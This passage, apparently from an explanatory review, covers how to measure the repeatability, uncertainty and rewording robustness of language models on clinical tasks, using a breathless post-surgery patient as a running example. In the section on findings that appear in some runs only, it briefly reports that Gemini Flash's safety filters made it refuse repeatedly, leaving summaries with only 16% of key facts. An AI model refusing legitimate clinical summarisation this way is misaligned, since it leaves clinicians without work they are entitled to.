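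The simplest way to use the variation between runs is to run the model several times and take the most frequent final answer, a majority vote that researchers call self-consistency. If the model has a 70% chance of answering embolism on each run, embolism wins a majority in 84% of five-run votes and 95% of 15-run votes.

With enough runs, voting here gives the same answer as greedy decoding but takes much more computation. The two can differ when a model words one diagnosis in several ways. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.30 to "pneumonia", 0.25 to "pulmonary embolism", 0.25 to "PE" and 0.20 to "blood clot in the lung". Greedy decoding and beam search both answer pneumonia, the most probable wording. A vote that groups answers by meaning chooses pulmonary embolism, with about 70% of the votes. The methods can also differ when many chains of reasoning lead to one diagnosis, because greedy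 decoding follows only one of them.

Voting across repeated runs can raise accuracy only where the correct answer is also the most frequent. If the software displays only that answer, the doctor doesn't see the alternatives. Showing "embolism 7, pneumonia 2, heart failure 1" requires no further runs and makes clear that the model gave different diagnoses.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy reduces that tally to one number. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model outputs, describes the usual procedure. A program samples K answers and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides. The share of answers in group k is pₖ, and the semantic entropy is

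H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

For the ten runs on the breathless patient,

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If all ten runs agreed, H would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if seven of them were embolism.

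Mutual implication is a stricter test than clinical equivalence. "Pulmonary embolism from a clot in the leg" implies "pulmonary embolism", but the reverse does not hold, so the test puts them in separate groups. If the seven embolism answers split four and three for this reason, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, though the doctor would treat the patient the same way. An evaluator who wants to measure disagreements about care has to adjust the grouping.

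Semantic entropy is noisy in small samples. Ten runs that happened to split 9–1 would give 0.33, while ten that split 5–3–2 would give 1.03. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify the method's main weaknesses as sampling noise and unstable grouping of answers of different lengths. Their remedy, which rewords the question and groups answers using several signals, outperformed strong existing methods on two sets of general-knowledge questions. *Do No Harm?* (2026) uses semantic entropy to evaluate medical chatbots on the web, asking each question five times. Five runs can produce only seven entropy values, so the scale is coarse.

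Temperature also changes the entropy. At T = 0.5 the probabilities for the breathless patient give an entropy of 0.35, and at T = 0 the entropy is zero whatever the original probabilities. A hospital that sets an alarm at, say, 0.5 nats would have to reset it after any change to the sampling settings.

### Does disagreement pick out the wrong answers?

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested semantic entropy on 1,810 medical exam questions in 11 specialties. Ten open models answered each question ten times. Each question had four options, so Testoni and Calixto could group the answers by the option chosen. They scored semantic entropy with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

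| Signal of uncertainty | Runs per question | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Signs of hesitation in the reasoning | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Probability of the whole greedy answer | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

*AUROC for two reasoning models in Testoni and Calixto's study. The signs of hesitation are the length of the reasoning, the number of questions the model poses to itself and the number of times it writes "Wait".*

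The results fit earlier clinical work on older models such as GPT-4, in which agreement between samples was generally better than token probabilities or stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. These signals worked better for diagnosis than for choice of treatment.

Semantic entropy was also reasonably well calibrated, meaning its confidence scores were fairly close to the actual share of correct answers. The average mismatch was about 5 percentage points for one model in the table and 7 for the other. However, these results come from exam questions with four options and one correct answer, while free-text diagnoses have no fixed options and need to be grouped by meaning.

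How well the uncertainty scores flagged errors depended on the model and the type of question. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC, but it answered only about half of the questions correctly in most of the common specialties. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations, but its uncertainty scores on those questions were the worst. A hospital choosing a model by AUROC alone could end up with one that makes many errors, even if it flags them well.

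### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking a model for its confidence takes only one run. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues asked 12 models to answer 1,965 multiple-choice questions, consisting of 655 originals and two rewordings of each, and to give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, and no model had a gap larger than six points.

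The weaker models also tended to be more confident. GPT-4o got 74% of the questions right with an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B got 46% right with an average confidence of about 76%. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

Those models are now old, but Ay and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5.5 Thinking in 2026. They gave it the records of 216 patients with bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm and asked it to predict delayed cerebral ischaemia, a later loss of blood supply to part of the brain. The model estimated the risk and rated its confidence at three points in each patient's stay. Average confidence was about 74 out of 100 for correct predictions and 73 for wrong ones. Predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong less often than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still wrong.

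The confidence rating was also less repeatable than the risk estimate. Ay and colleagues ran the model three times on 20 of the patients. Agreement across the runs was 0.97 for the risk estimate and 0.53 for the confidence rating, where 1 means perfect agreement. A doctor who saw "confidence 80" might get a different number by asking again, even though the risk estimate had hardly changed.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its probability

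Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, published in September 2026, used it to score possible diagnoses. For a case description c and a diagnosis d made of the tokens x₁ to x_N,

PPL(d | c) = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ ln P(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

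Hirosawa and colleagues took 392 published case reports and the lists of up to ten diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for each report. A separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then scored every diagnosis. A lower score means the diagnosis is more predictable after the case description.

Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43, compared with 133 for incorrect ones, and perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.67. In about nine lists out of ten, the correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average incorrect one, but this is an easy test because a few very improbable diagnoses raise the average. The correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than every incorrect one in only about a quarter of lists.

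GPT-4's own ordering put the correct diagnosis first in 214 (63%) of the 340 lists that contained it, while ordering by perplexity did so in 82 (24%). Re-sorting GPT-4's lists by perplexity would therefore have made them worse, although a larger scoring model might do better.

Part of the problem is that the perplexity formula averages over tokens. If "pneumonia" is one token with a probability of 0.2 for the breathless patient, its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. If "heart" has a probability of 0.1 and "failure" follows it with a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of "heart failure" is 1 ÷ √(0.1 × 0.9) = 3.3. Heart failure is the less probable diagnosis, but it gets the better score because its second word is easy to predict. Hirosawa and colleagues adjusted for the length of the diagnosis in a later analysis and still found a link between perplexity and correctness, so length doesn't explain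 the whole result.

### Finding the wrong sentence in a long note

A visit note contains dozens of statements, so a single score for the whole note can't show which one is wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to individual claims. It takes 25 sampled texts, labels each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and calculates the entropy of the labels. If 20 sampled notes put the knee replacement on the left and five on the right, the claim "left knee replacement" gets 0.50 nats. By the same formula, a claim that all 25 texts contradicted would get zero, so a checker needs to see the labels too.

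Token probabilities seem less useful at this scale. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on long non-medical tasks, such as multiplying matrices, in which a program can check every element. Confidence scores often failed to separate correct elements from incorrect ones, even when they could separate correct lines from incorrect ones. Reasoning before answering made the outputs more accurate but the confidence scores worse at ranking them. The results may differ for clinical notes, but those are no easier to check, because each statement can be worded correctly in several ways.

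### When every run is wrong

*HalluScan* treats low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact, but entropy is also low when a model gives the same wrong answer on every run. If all ten runs diagnose pneumonia in a patient who has an embolism, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct. The formula uses only the model's own answers, so it cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share. More samples would not help, and majority voting has the same weakness.

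D'Amario and colleagues ran four models ten times on each question at three temperatures and recorded the questions on which all ten runs chose the same option. At a temperature of 0.3, this happened 65 times across the four models, and the repeated answer was wrong in 31 of those cases. Diabetica-7B gave the same answer in all ten runs on 29 questions, and 16 of those answers were wrong.

For the best model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, unanimity was still some indication that an answer was correct. At that temperature, it was right on 14 of its 25 unanimous questions (56%), compared with 35% of all questions under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, it was unanimous on only 14 questions and right on ten of them, while Diabetica-7B was wrong on seven of its ten unanimous questions. Raising the temperature is therefore not a general way to expose consistent errors.

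GPT-5.5 Thinking, a much stronger model, showed a similar gap between agreement and correctness in the brain-haemorrhage study. Its repeated risk estimates were nearly identical, but their AUROC for the actual outcome was only 0.70 to 0.75, about the same as that of two experienced specialists.

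## Measuring whether repeated runs agree

Researchers measure agreement between runs in several ways, and the results can differ widely. The breathless patient's ten runs split 7–2–1 among embolism, pneumonia and heart failure. Their agreement is 0% if all ten must match, 49% if it is the share of pairs of runs that match, and 70% if it is the share of runs that give the most common answer.

### Counting matching answers

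Under the strictest rule, a case is consistent only if every run gives the same answer. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) applied this rule in *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*. They put 79 questions about lung cancer to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, asking each model every question five times. Two thoracic surgeons classed a question as reproducible only if all five answers would leave a patient with the same understanding. Between 88.6% and 96.2% of the questions passed, depending on the model. The surgeons reached these verdicts together, so the study can't show how often two reviewers working separately would have disagreed.

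This rule gets harder to satisfy as the number of runs grows. If a model gives its usual answer on 95% of runs, three runs will all give that answer about 86% of the time, five runs 77% and ten runs 60%. The same model will therefore look more consistent in a study with three runs per question than in one with ten.

Pairwise agreement avoids this problem. It is the share of all pairs of runs that give the same answer. If n is the number of runs and nₖ is the number that give answer k,

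Pairwise agreement = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

For the breathless patient this is (7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (10 × 9) = 44 ÷ 90, so 22 of the 45 pairs agree, or 49%. The figure estimates the chance that two doctors who each ask once will get the same diagnosis. More runs make it more precise but don't systematically lower it.

The share of runs giving the most common answer is easier to understand than pairwise agreement and more lenient, but it doesn't reflect how the other runs split. If seven of ten runs diagnose embolism and three diagnose pneumonia, the share is 70%. It is also 70% if those three runs each give a different diagnosis. Pairwise agreement is 53% in the first case and 47% in the second.

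### Agreement beyond chance

Two runs can agree often for an uninteresting reason. If a model answers "no clot" for nearly every patient, its runs will match most of the time even if it picks the few positive cases at random. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the runs gave their answers at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of answers, while Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. In Fleiss' version, Pₒ is the pairwise agreement averaged over all patients. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a paper on turning software requirements into logical formulas, notes that the formula above is the term for a single case in this average.

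Kappa needs many patients because Pₑ is calculated from the mix of answers across all of them. For the breathless patient alone, Pₑ would be 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, which is higher than the observed 0.49, so kappa would be −0.11. With one patient, kappa is always negative unless every answer is identical, in which case it is undefined.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, report three measures of agreement for the same runs. They gave models 60 invented ethical dilemmas, each with a yes-or-no question, and ran every case three times with the temperature requested at zero. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all three times in 51 cases, or 85%. In the other nine, two runs matched and one differed, so one pair in three agreed. Pairwise agreement across all 60 cases was therefore 90%. Because DeepSeek-R1 answered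 yes 44% of the time, about 51% of pairs would agree by chance, and correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa is harder to interpret for rare findings. Suppose a model reads 100 scans twice and reports a clot in five of them each time, but never in the same five. The two runs agree on 90 scans, all of them negative. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so

κ = (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

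In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) analyse a table with the same proportions as an example of a known paradox, in which kappa is very low despite high agreement. They prefer measures that stay close to the raw agreement. The B-statistic they recommend is 0.895 for this table, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, is 0.89. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also suggests AC1 as an alternative to kappa when a disease is rare, but notes that the usual labels for kappa values do not apply to AC1.

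For a clinician, though, kappa is arguably the better warning here. Each time one run reported a clot, the other did not, so ten patients would have received different treatment depending on which run their doctor saw. An AC1 of 0.89 doesn't show this. Shankar and Bangdiwala mention an older proposal by Cicchetti and Feinstein to report agreement on positive and negative answers separately, which is more useful to a hospital than any single coefficient. In this example, the other run repeated none of the ten positive reports and 180 of the 190 negative ones.

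The paradox matters less when the answers are spread evenly. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, which gave both models medical laboratory exams three times, found Fleiss' kappas between 0.72 and 0.84. If the questions had five options and the models chose each equally often, those kappas would correspond to pairwise agreement of about 78% to 87%.

### When the output is a number

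Pairwise agreement is of little use for risk estimates, because 31% and 32% would count as different answers. Researchers instead use the intraclass correlation, which in its simplest form is

ICC = variance between patients ÷ (variance between patients + variance between runs)

An ICC near 1 means that nearly all the variation comes from differences between patients. Suppose a model's estimates of a patient's clot risk vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On a mixed ward where patients' risks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the ICC is 400 ÷ 425 = 0.94. Among patients already referred for a scan, whose risks might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.50. An ICC from one group of patients therefore can't be applied to another, because it changes even when the model's consistency does not. The standard deviation between runs, which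 the FDA's draft guidance suggests reporting, is 5 points in both groups.

The ICC also has several versions. If every estimate in the second run is 10 points higher than in the first, a version that measures only whether patients keep their relative positions equals 1, while one that measures absolute agreement is lower.

Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, asked five chatbots to find 270 known problems in 100 prescriptions and repeated the test 24 hours later. ChatGPT (the older GPT-4o-mini) found the fewest, 45%, but had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.94 between the two runs, which the researchers class as excellent. Kimi found 70% and had an ICC of 0.95. If Huang and colleagues calculated the ICC from the number of problems found in each prescription, the score they used to compare the models, it would also miss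 some changes. A model that finds only a drug interaction in a prescription on the first day and only a wrong dose on the second has the same count both times.

### Notes that match in wording or in meaning

A visit note has no single answer to compare across runs, so researchers compare whole texts. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, 12 models each wrote ten notes from each of 112 transcripts of role-played consultations, with the temperature set to zero. The researchers paired each model's notes on the same consultation, counted the pairs that matched character for character, and measured how similar the paired notes were in meaning with BERTScore. They also used BERTScore to compare each note with one written by an expert.

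| Model | Identical pairs (%) | Similarity between runs | Similarity to expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 80 | 100 | 85.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 96.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 97.4 | 87.3 |

*Medians over the 112 consultations for six of the 12 models. The similarity scores are BERTScores out of 100.*

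In a typical consultation, no two of GPT-4o's ten notes were word-for-word the same, yet their similarity in meaning was 97.5. Llama 3.1-70B scored 80% on exact matches, which is the score when nine of ten notes are identical and one differs, because 36 of the 45 pairs then match.

The researchers conclude that all the models were stable, and that similarity of meaning alone may be enough to measure stability. The models may be stable, but BERTScore is weak evidence of that. Every note followed the same headings and described the same consultation, so even notes with important differences would share most of their content. In Li and colleagues' test of chest X-ray reports, harmful rewrites of negated findings averaged 98 on BERTScore. Scores from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable, but two notes could clearly have a similarity of 97.5 even if one recorded a swollen calf and the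 other denied it.

Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest model, was perfectly repeatable, but its output was the furthest from the experts' notes. Claude 3.5 Haiku was just as repeatable, and its output was about five points closer.

### Scoring meaning and token probabilities

Shyr and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 518 medical licensing questions, rewritten so that the models had to answer in their own words, and 90 real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. Three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B) answered each question and case 100 times under each of five sets of instructions, producing 912,000 outputs. The models sampled from the 30 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.5.

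To measure repeatability in meaning, Shyr and colleagues used a separate model trained on clinical text to turn each output into a single vector, called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For R runs with embeddings e₁ to e_R, the score averages this over all pairs and then rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

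S̄ = 2 ÷ (R(R − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵣ, eₛ), summed over all pairs r < s

Semantic repeatability = (S̄ + 1) ÷ 2

The rescaling makes differences look smaller. The vectors for two outputs about the same patient will hardly ever point in opposite directions, so the lower half of the scale is almost unused. If the average cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score falls only from 0.95 to 0.80, and two unrelated texts still score 0.5. Doubling the score and subtracting one recovers the average cosine.

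Shyr and colleagues also removed filler words such as "an" and "the" before calculating their scores. Standard lists of such words often include "no" and "not". If theirs did, "no evidence of embolism" and "evidence of embolism" would be scored as identical.

The other score, internal repeatability, uses token probabilities. At each position in an output, it calculates the entropy of the 30 most probable tokens, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability among them. It then averages the entropy over all positions and all runs to get H̄:

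Internal repeatability = 1 − H̄ ÷ log₂ 30

This formula doesn't measure whether runs agree, because it never compares one run with another. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer and gives every token a probability of 1 except the one that opens the diagnosis, where it gives embolism 0.7, pneumonia 0.2 and heart failure 0.1. That token has an entropy of 1.16 bits, so the average over the answer is 0.012 bits and the score is 0.998. Yet three runs in ten give a diagnosis other than embolism. Another model whose runs all diagnose embolism would score only 0.80 if it split its probability evenly between two synonyms at every token, because its average entropy would be 1 bit.

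Shyr and colleagues adapted both scores to measure reproducibility across the five sets of instructions. To compare meaning, they averaged the 100 embeddings for each set and compared the five averages. Averaging removes disagreement between runs. If half the runs under every set of instructions said embolism and half said pneumonia, the five averages would be almost identical and the score close to 1, but two doctors using different instructions would get different diagnoses half the time. The internal score compares average entropy, which could be the same under two sets of instructions that lead to different diagnoses.

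Llama 3.2-1B scored highest on semantic reproducibility for both the exam questions and the real cases. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a small model has less capacity to overfit to patterns in particular instructions. A model this small may also follow instructions poorly and write much the same text whichever it receives, and the score can't distinguish this from robustness. GPT-4's answers were more alike in meaning when it was told to use Bayesian reasoning, so a repeatability score describes a model together with its instructions.

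### A finding that appears in some runs only

A score for a whole text can't show which part of it changed. Laxman (2026), in *Stochastic Incompleteness*, had eight models each discuss one heart attack case 50 times, in 30-turn conversations that ended with a request for a summary. Laxman then checked the summaries for 16 important facts. Llama 4 Scout included the blocked coronary artery that had caused the heart attack in only 22% of its summaries, although it identified the blockage when asked directly. Laxman found no false statements in Scout's 50 summaries, so a check for fabrications would have passed them all.

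Even pairwise agreement on this one fact would be misleading. The artery appears in 11 of the 50 summaries, so 65% of pairs agree on whether to mention it, but in nearly all of those pairs both summaries leave it out. Both mention it in fewer than 5% of pairs.

Laxman's own measure of variation, which like Shyr and colleagues' score compares embeddings of whole texts, marked Scout as the least stable of the eight models. But neither this measure nor Scout's average accuracy of 55% could show that the artery was missing. If Scout had omitted the artery every time, its summaries would probably have looked steadier. Similarly, Gemini Flash, whose safety filters made it refuse repeatedly, produced outputs that varied little but contained only 16% of the facts.

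This was one case, one author and 50 runs per model, so the 22% is weak evidence of how often models omit findings in general. The method of counting facts one by one is more useful. For the breathless patient, a doctor could list the recent operation, the oxygen level, any previous clots and the current medicines, and record the share of summaries that mention each. A fact that appears in only 60% of runs is a problem even if the summaries are otherwise nearly identical.

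### Judging whether a difference matters

Clinicians can also compare a model's answers. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. Physicians compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them. They ignored differences in wording and classed each pair as completely consistent, substantially consistent, meaningfully different or contradictory. A difference was meaningful if it could change what the patient did, for example by changing the urgency or medication. Xiao and colleagues combined the two consistent classes.

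| Model | Clinically consistent | Meaningfully different | Contradictory | Acceptable answers, first and second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 88.0%, 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 81.3%, 80.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 12.0% | 3.3% | 74.0%, 72.0% |

ChatGPT-5.5's 0.7% is a single contradictory pair. The share of acceptable answers barely changed between rounds for any model, although between 6% and 15% of the pairs differed enough to affect the patient. In two of ChatGPT-5.5's pairs and eight of Grok 4.1's, the recommended urgency changed by at least two levels on a five-level scale, or switched between emergency care and routine or home care. A patient who is breathless a week after surgery could be told to call an ambulance in one conversation and to book a routine appointment in another.

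These measures come close to clinical equivalence as defined earlier, but they have limits. Xiao and colleagues used public websites and couldn't check whether the companies had changed the models between rounds, so some differences may not be due to random sampling. Comparing only two runs also misses many unstable answers. If a model gives unsafe advice on one run in ten, a pair of runs will disagree only 18% of the time. Two answers can also agree and both be unsafe, as Xiao and colleagues warn.

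Consistency can be measured even on clinical decisions that have no right answer. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, tested six models on four decisions on which doctors are known to differ, such as whether to restart an anticoagulant before sending home a patient whose bleeding ulcer had just been treated. Each model answered each question five times, and the study scored consistency as the share of runs that gave the most common recommendation.

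Of the 24 combinations of model and question, 12 were unanimous, six split four to one and six split three to two. The last group scored 0.60, the lowest possible score for five yes-or-no answers. A coin tossed five times would score 0.69 on average. Across all 24 combinations, the average score is 0.85. Average pairwise agreement is 0.75, compared with 0.50 for a coin.

OpenEvidence, a model trained on biomedical literature, gave the same recommendation in every run on each of the four questions. On the anticoagulant question, it recommended restarting, as did most runs of only two other models. The remaining three advised waiting. Landon and colleagues note that no model mentioned the uncertainty in the cases. When doctors reasonably disagree, a model that gives the same confident recommendation five times may mislead more than one that varies, because the variation at least shows that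 the decision is close.

In a summary for Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, the same researchers advise doctors to repeat the question or ask more than one model. Repeating the question once is a weak check, because a model that recommends restarting the drug on 60% of runs and waiting on 40% will still give the same recommendation twice 52% of the time.

### Can automatic scores replace readers?

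Reading hundreds of pairs takes time, so an automatic score would help. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores outside medicine. Three small open models answered 100 general questions ten times each, and 2,976 people rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE correlated with these ratings at 0.71 to 0.74. The best existing score, which compares embeddings of whole texts, reached 0.75. When Wu and colleagues instead scored how well each answer matched the other nine, the correlation was 0.80, higher than for semantic entropy.

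Those are fairly high correlations, but clinical notes would be a harder test. The answers averaged only 53 tokens. One model, Mistral, also answered questions from real users. Those answers averaged 134 tokens, and the four scores' correlations with people's ratings of answer pairs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. The raters also judged whether answers were similar in meaning, not whether the differences would affect care. A member of the public might well rate two answers as close in meaning when one gives a preventive dose of enoxaparin and the other a treatment dose. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim rejected automatic similarity scores for this reason and had surgeons read the answers. Wu and colleagues also recommend more human evaluation.

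### How many runs are enough

Ten runs provide only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer for one patient. If the model answers "embolism" in seven of ten runs, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is about 40% to 89%. If it does so in 35 of 50, the interval is 56% to 81%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

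*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) confirmed this pattern by running a model 5,000 times on one photograph of a lecture board, and used 50 runs because further runs added little. Fifty is reasonable for an average score, though such a curve flattens gradually and has no natural stopping point. Wu and colleagues used ten runs, citing earlier work that found ten enough to capture the range of meanings in a model's answers.

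Detecting a rare but dangerous answer takes more runs. If a model tells a breathless patient to stay at home in one run out of 20, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that advice at least once. At the same 95% level, a model that gives five identical answers could still give a different one on up to 45% of runs, and a model that gives ten could do so on up to 26%.

Adding runs until the results settle can be misleading. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) first defined a result as stable once the running average stayed close to the average of all the runs. The two averages are equal at the last run, so every result eventually passed. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which measures how often AI search engines mention particular brands, similarly points out that drawing samples of nine from the same ten runs makes the uncertainty look too small, because the samples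 are nearly identical.

For comparing models by their average agreement, testing more patients is better than doing more runs per patient. With 1,000 outputs, two runs on each of 500 patients would estimate a true pairwise agreement of 90% to within about 3 percentage points. Fifty runs on each of 20 patients would measure agreement well for those 20 but give a much less certain estimate for other patients. A hospital could use two or three runs on several hundred ordinary cases to choose a model, then about 60 runs on each of a few high-risk cases, such as breathlessness after surgery. Sixty runs on 20 such cases would produce 1,200 outputs, which would be inexpensive to generate but would take clinicians days to read unless a program could first group the answers by diagnosis and recommended action.

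## Measuring whether the answer survives a change of wording

A model can give the same answer every time a doctor submits the same record, but a different answer when the record describes the same patient in other words. The model computes its probabilities from the exact words of the input, so changing the wording changes the probabilities. Suppose the knee-replacement patient's record says "breathless", and the model assigns embolism a probability of 0.46, pneumonia 0.44 and heart failure 0.10. If the record said "short of breath" instead, embolism might fall to 0.44 and pneumonia rise to 0.46. With greedy decoding, the model would then diagnose embolism on every run with the first record and pneumonia on every run with the second, so it would pass a repeatability test on either record alone.

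At a sampling temperature of 1, the same change would have a much smaller effect, lowering the share of runs that answer embolism from 46% to 44%. Switching off sampling makes a model more repeatable, but when two diagnoses are nearly tied, a trivial rewording can then change the answer completely.

### The flip rate

To test for this, a researcher writes versions of a case that differ only in what should not matter, such as phrasing, the order of the findings, layout, tone or an irrelevant remark. The instructions to the model stay the same. The researcher then counts how often the answer differs from the answer to the original. For a case with m new versions,

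Flip rate = (1/m) × Σⱼ 1[aⱼ ≠ a₀]

Here a₀ is the answer to the original, aⱼ is the answer to version j, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging over all cases gives the model's flip rate.

Some studies count only flips from correct answers. Suppose a model diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and a researcher rewords each record once. Seven right answers become wrong, five wrong answers become right, and six wrong answers change to a different wrong answer. The flip rate is 18% across all answers and 10% (7 out of 70) across the correct ones. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 68%. A doctor doesn't know which answers are correct, so the 18% describes how often doctors would see a diagnosis change. The 10% measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on the wording, but it excludes every patient the model got wrong at first.

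Both rates treat one wording as the original, although it has no special status. If a model answers embolism for seven of ten wordings and pneumonia for the other three, the flip rate is 33% when the original is one of the seven and 78% when it is one of the three. Pairwise agreement across all ten wordings is 53% whichever wording is the original.

### Reworded exam questions

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis*, measured the flip rates of 16 open models, seven general and nine medical. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, reordering sentences or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones.

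A rewording test works only if the rewordings keep the original meaning. Embedding scores can be high even when a rewording adds or drops a negation, so the researchers kept a rewording only if it and the original implied each other, the same test that semantic entropy applies to answers. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the remaining rewordings, leaving 1,761 of the 2,000. To exclude random variation, the researchers took the answer option with the highest probability.

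Flip rates ranged from 7% to 17%, depending on the model and the question set. At least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct on 15% to 37% of questions. Like the rule that every run must match, this second measure gets stricter as the number of versions grows.

The flips were concentrated in certain questions. If every rewording had the same 12% chance of changing the answer, the share of nine rewordings that changed it would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 between questions. The actual standard deviation was around 0.2 for most models. A hospital could therefore look for the cases where the answer flips and send those to a clinician.

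Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate model on the harder question set, answering 72% of the original questions correctly, but it also had the highest share of questions where rewording changed whether its answer was correct, 37%. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest share, 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. A model that gets a question wrong in every wording counts as stable on that question.

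Rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with lay ones caused the most flips, and changing abbreviations caused fewer. Patients typing into a chatbot will mostly use lay terms. The medical models did not consistently flip less often than the general ones. All 16 models were small, though, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Alkaeed and colleagues ran them in a compressed form. LLaMA3.1-8B's flip rate on the easier set was 7% when compressed and 3% at full precision.

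*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025, later published in *npj Digital Medicine*) changed the format of exam questions instead of their wording. Wen and colleagues shuffled the answer options, increased their number to 26, and turned each question into a true-or-false statement. They used only questions that all the large models had answered correctly, so they counted only flips from correct answers. Most large models kept their answers when the options moved, but the small ones often didn't, which suggests the small models had partly memorised where the answer was. Wen and colleagues note that choosing questions this way favours easy ones, which makes the models look more consistent than they are.

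### Accuracy can stay the same while answers change

When questions are reworded, a model may get some newly right and others newly wrong, so its accuracy can stay the same, as in the example of the 100 patients. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this outside medicine in *Same Question, Different Answers*, where 13 models answered factual and mathematical questions in their own words. They switched off sampling and compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across several paraphrases. Accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the two results differed, reached just over 23%.

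GPT-4o got 79.2% of one set of mathematics questions right by either method, but its result changed between methods on 9.7% of the questions. Very small models had the highest mismatch rates, which on the factual questions include switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Stronger models had lower rates, but GPT-4.1 still had a mismatch rate of 3% on school mathematics and 14% on a set of difficult factual questions.

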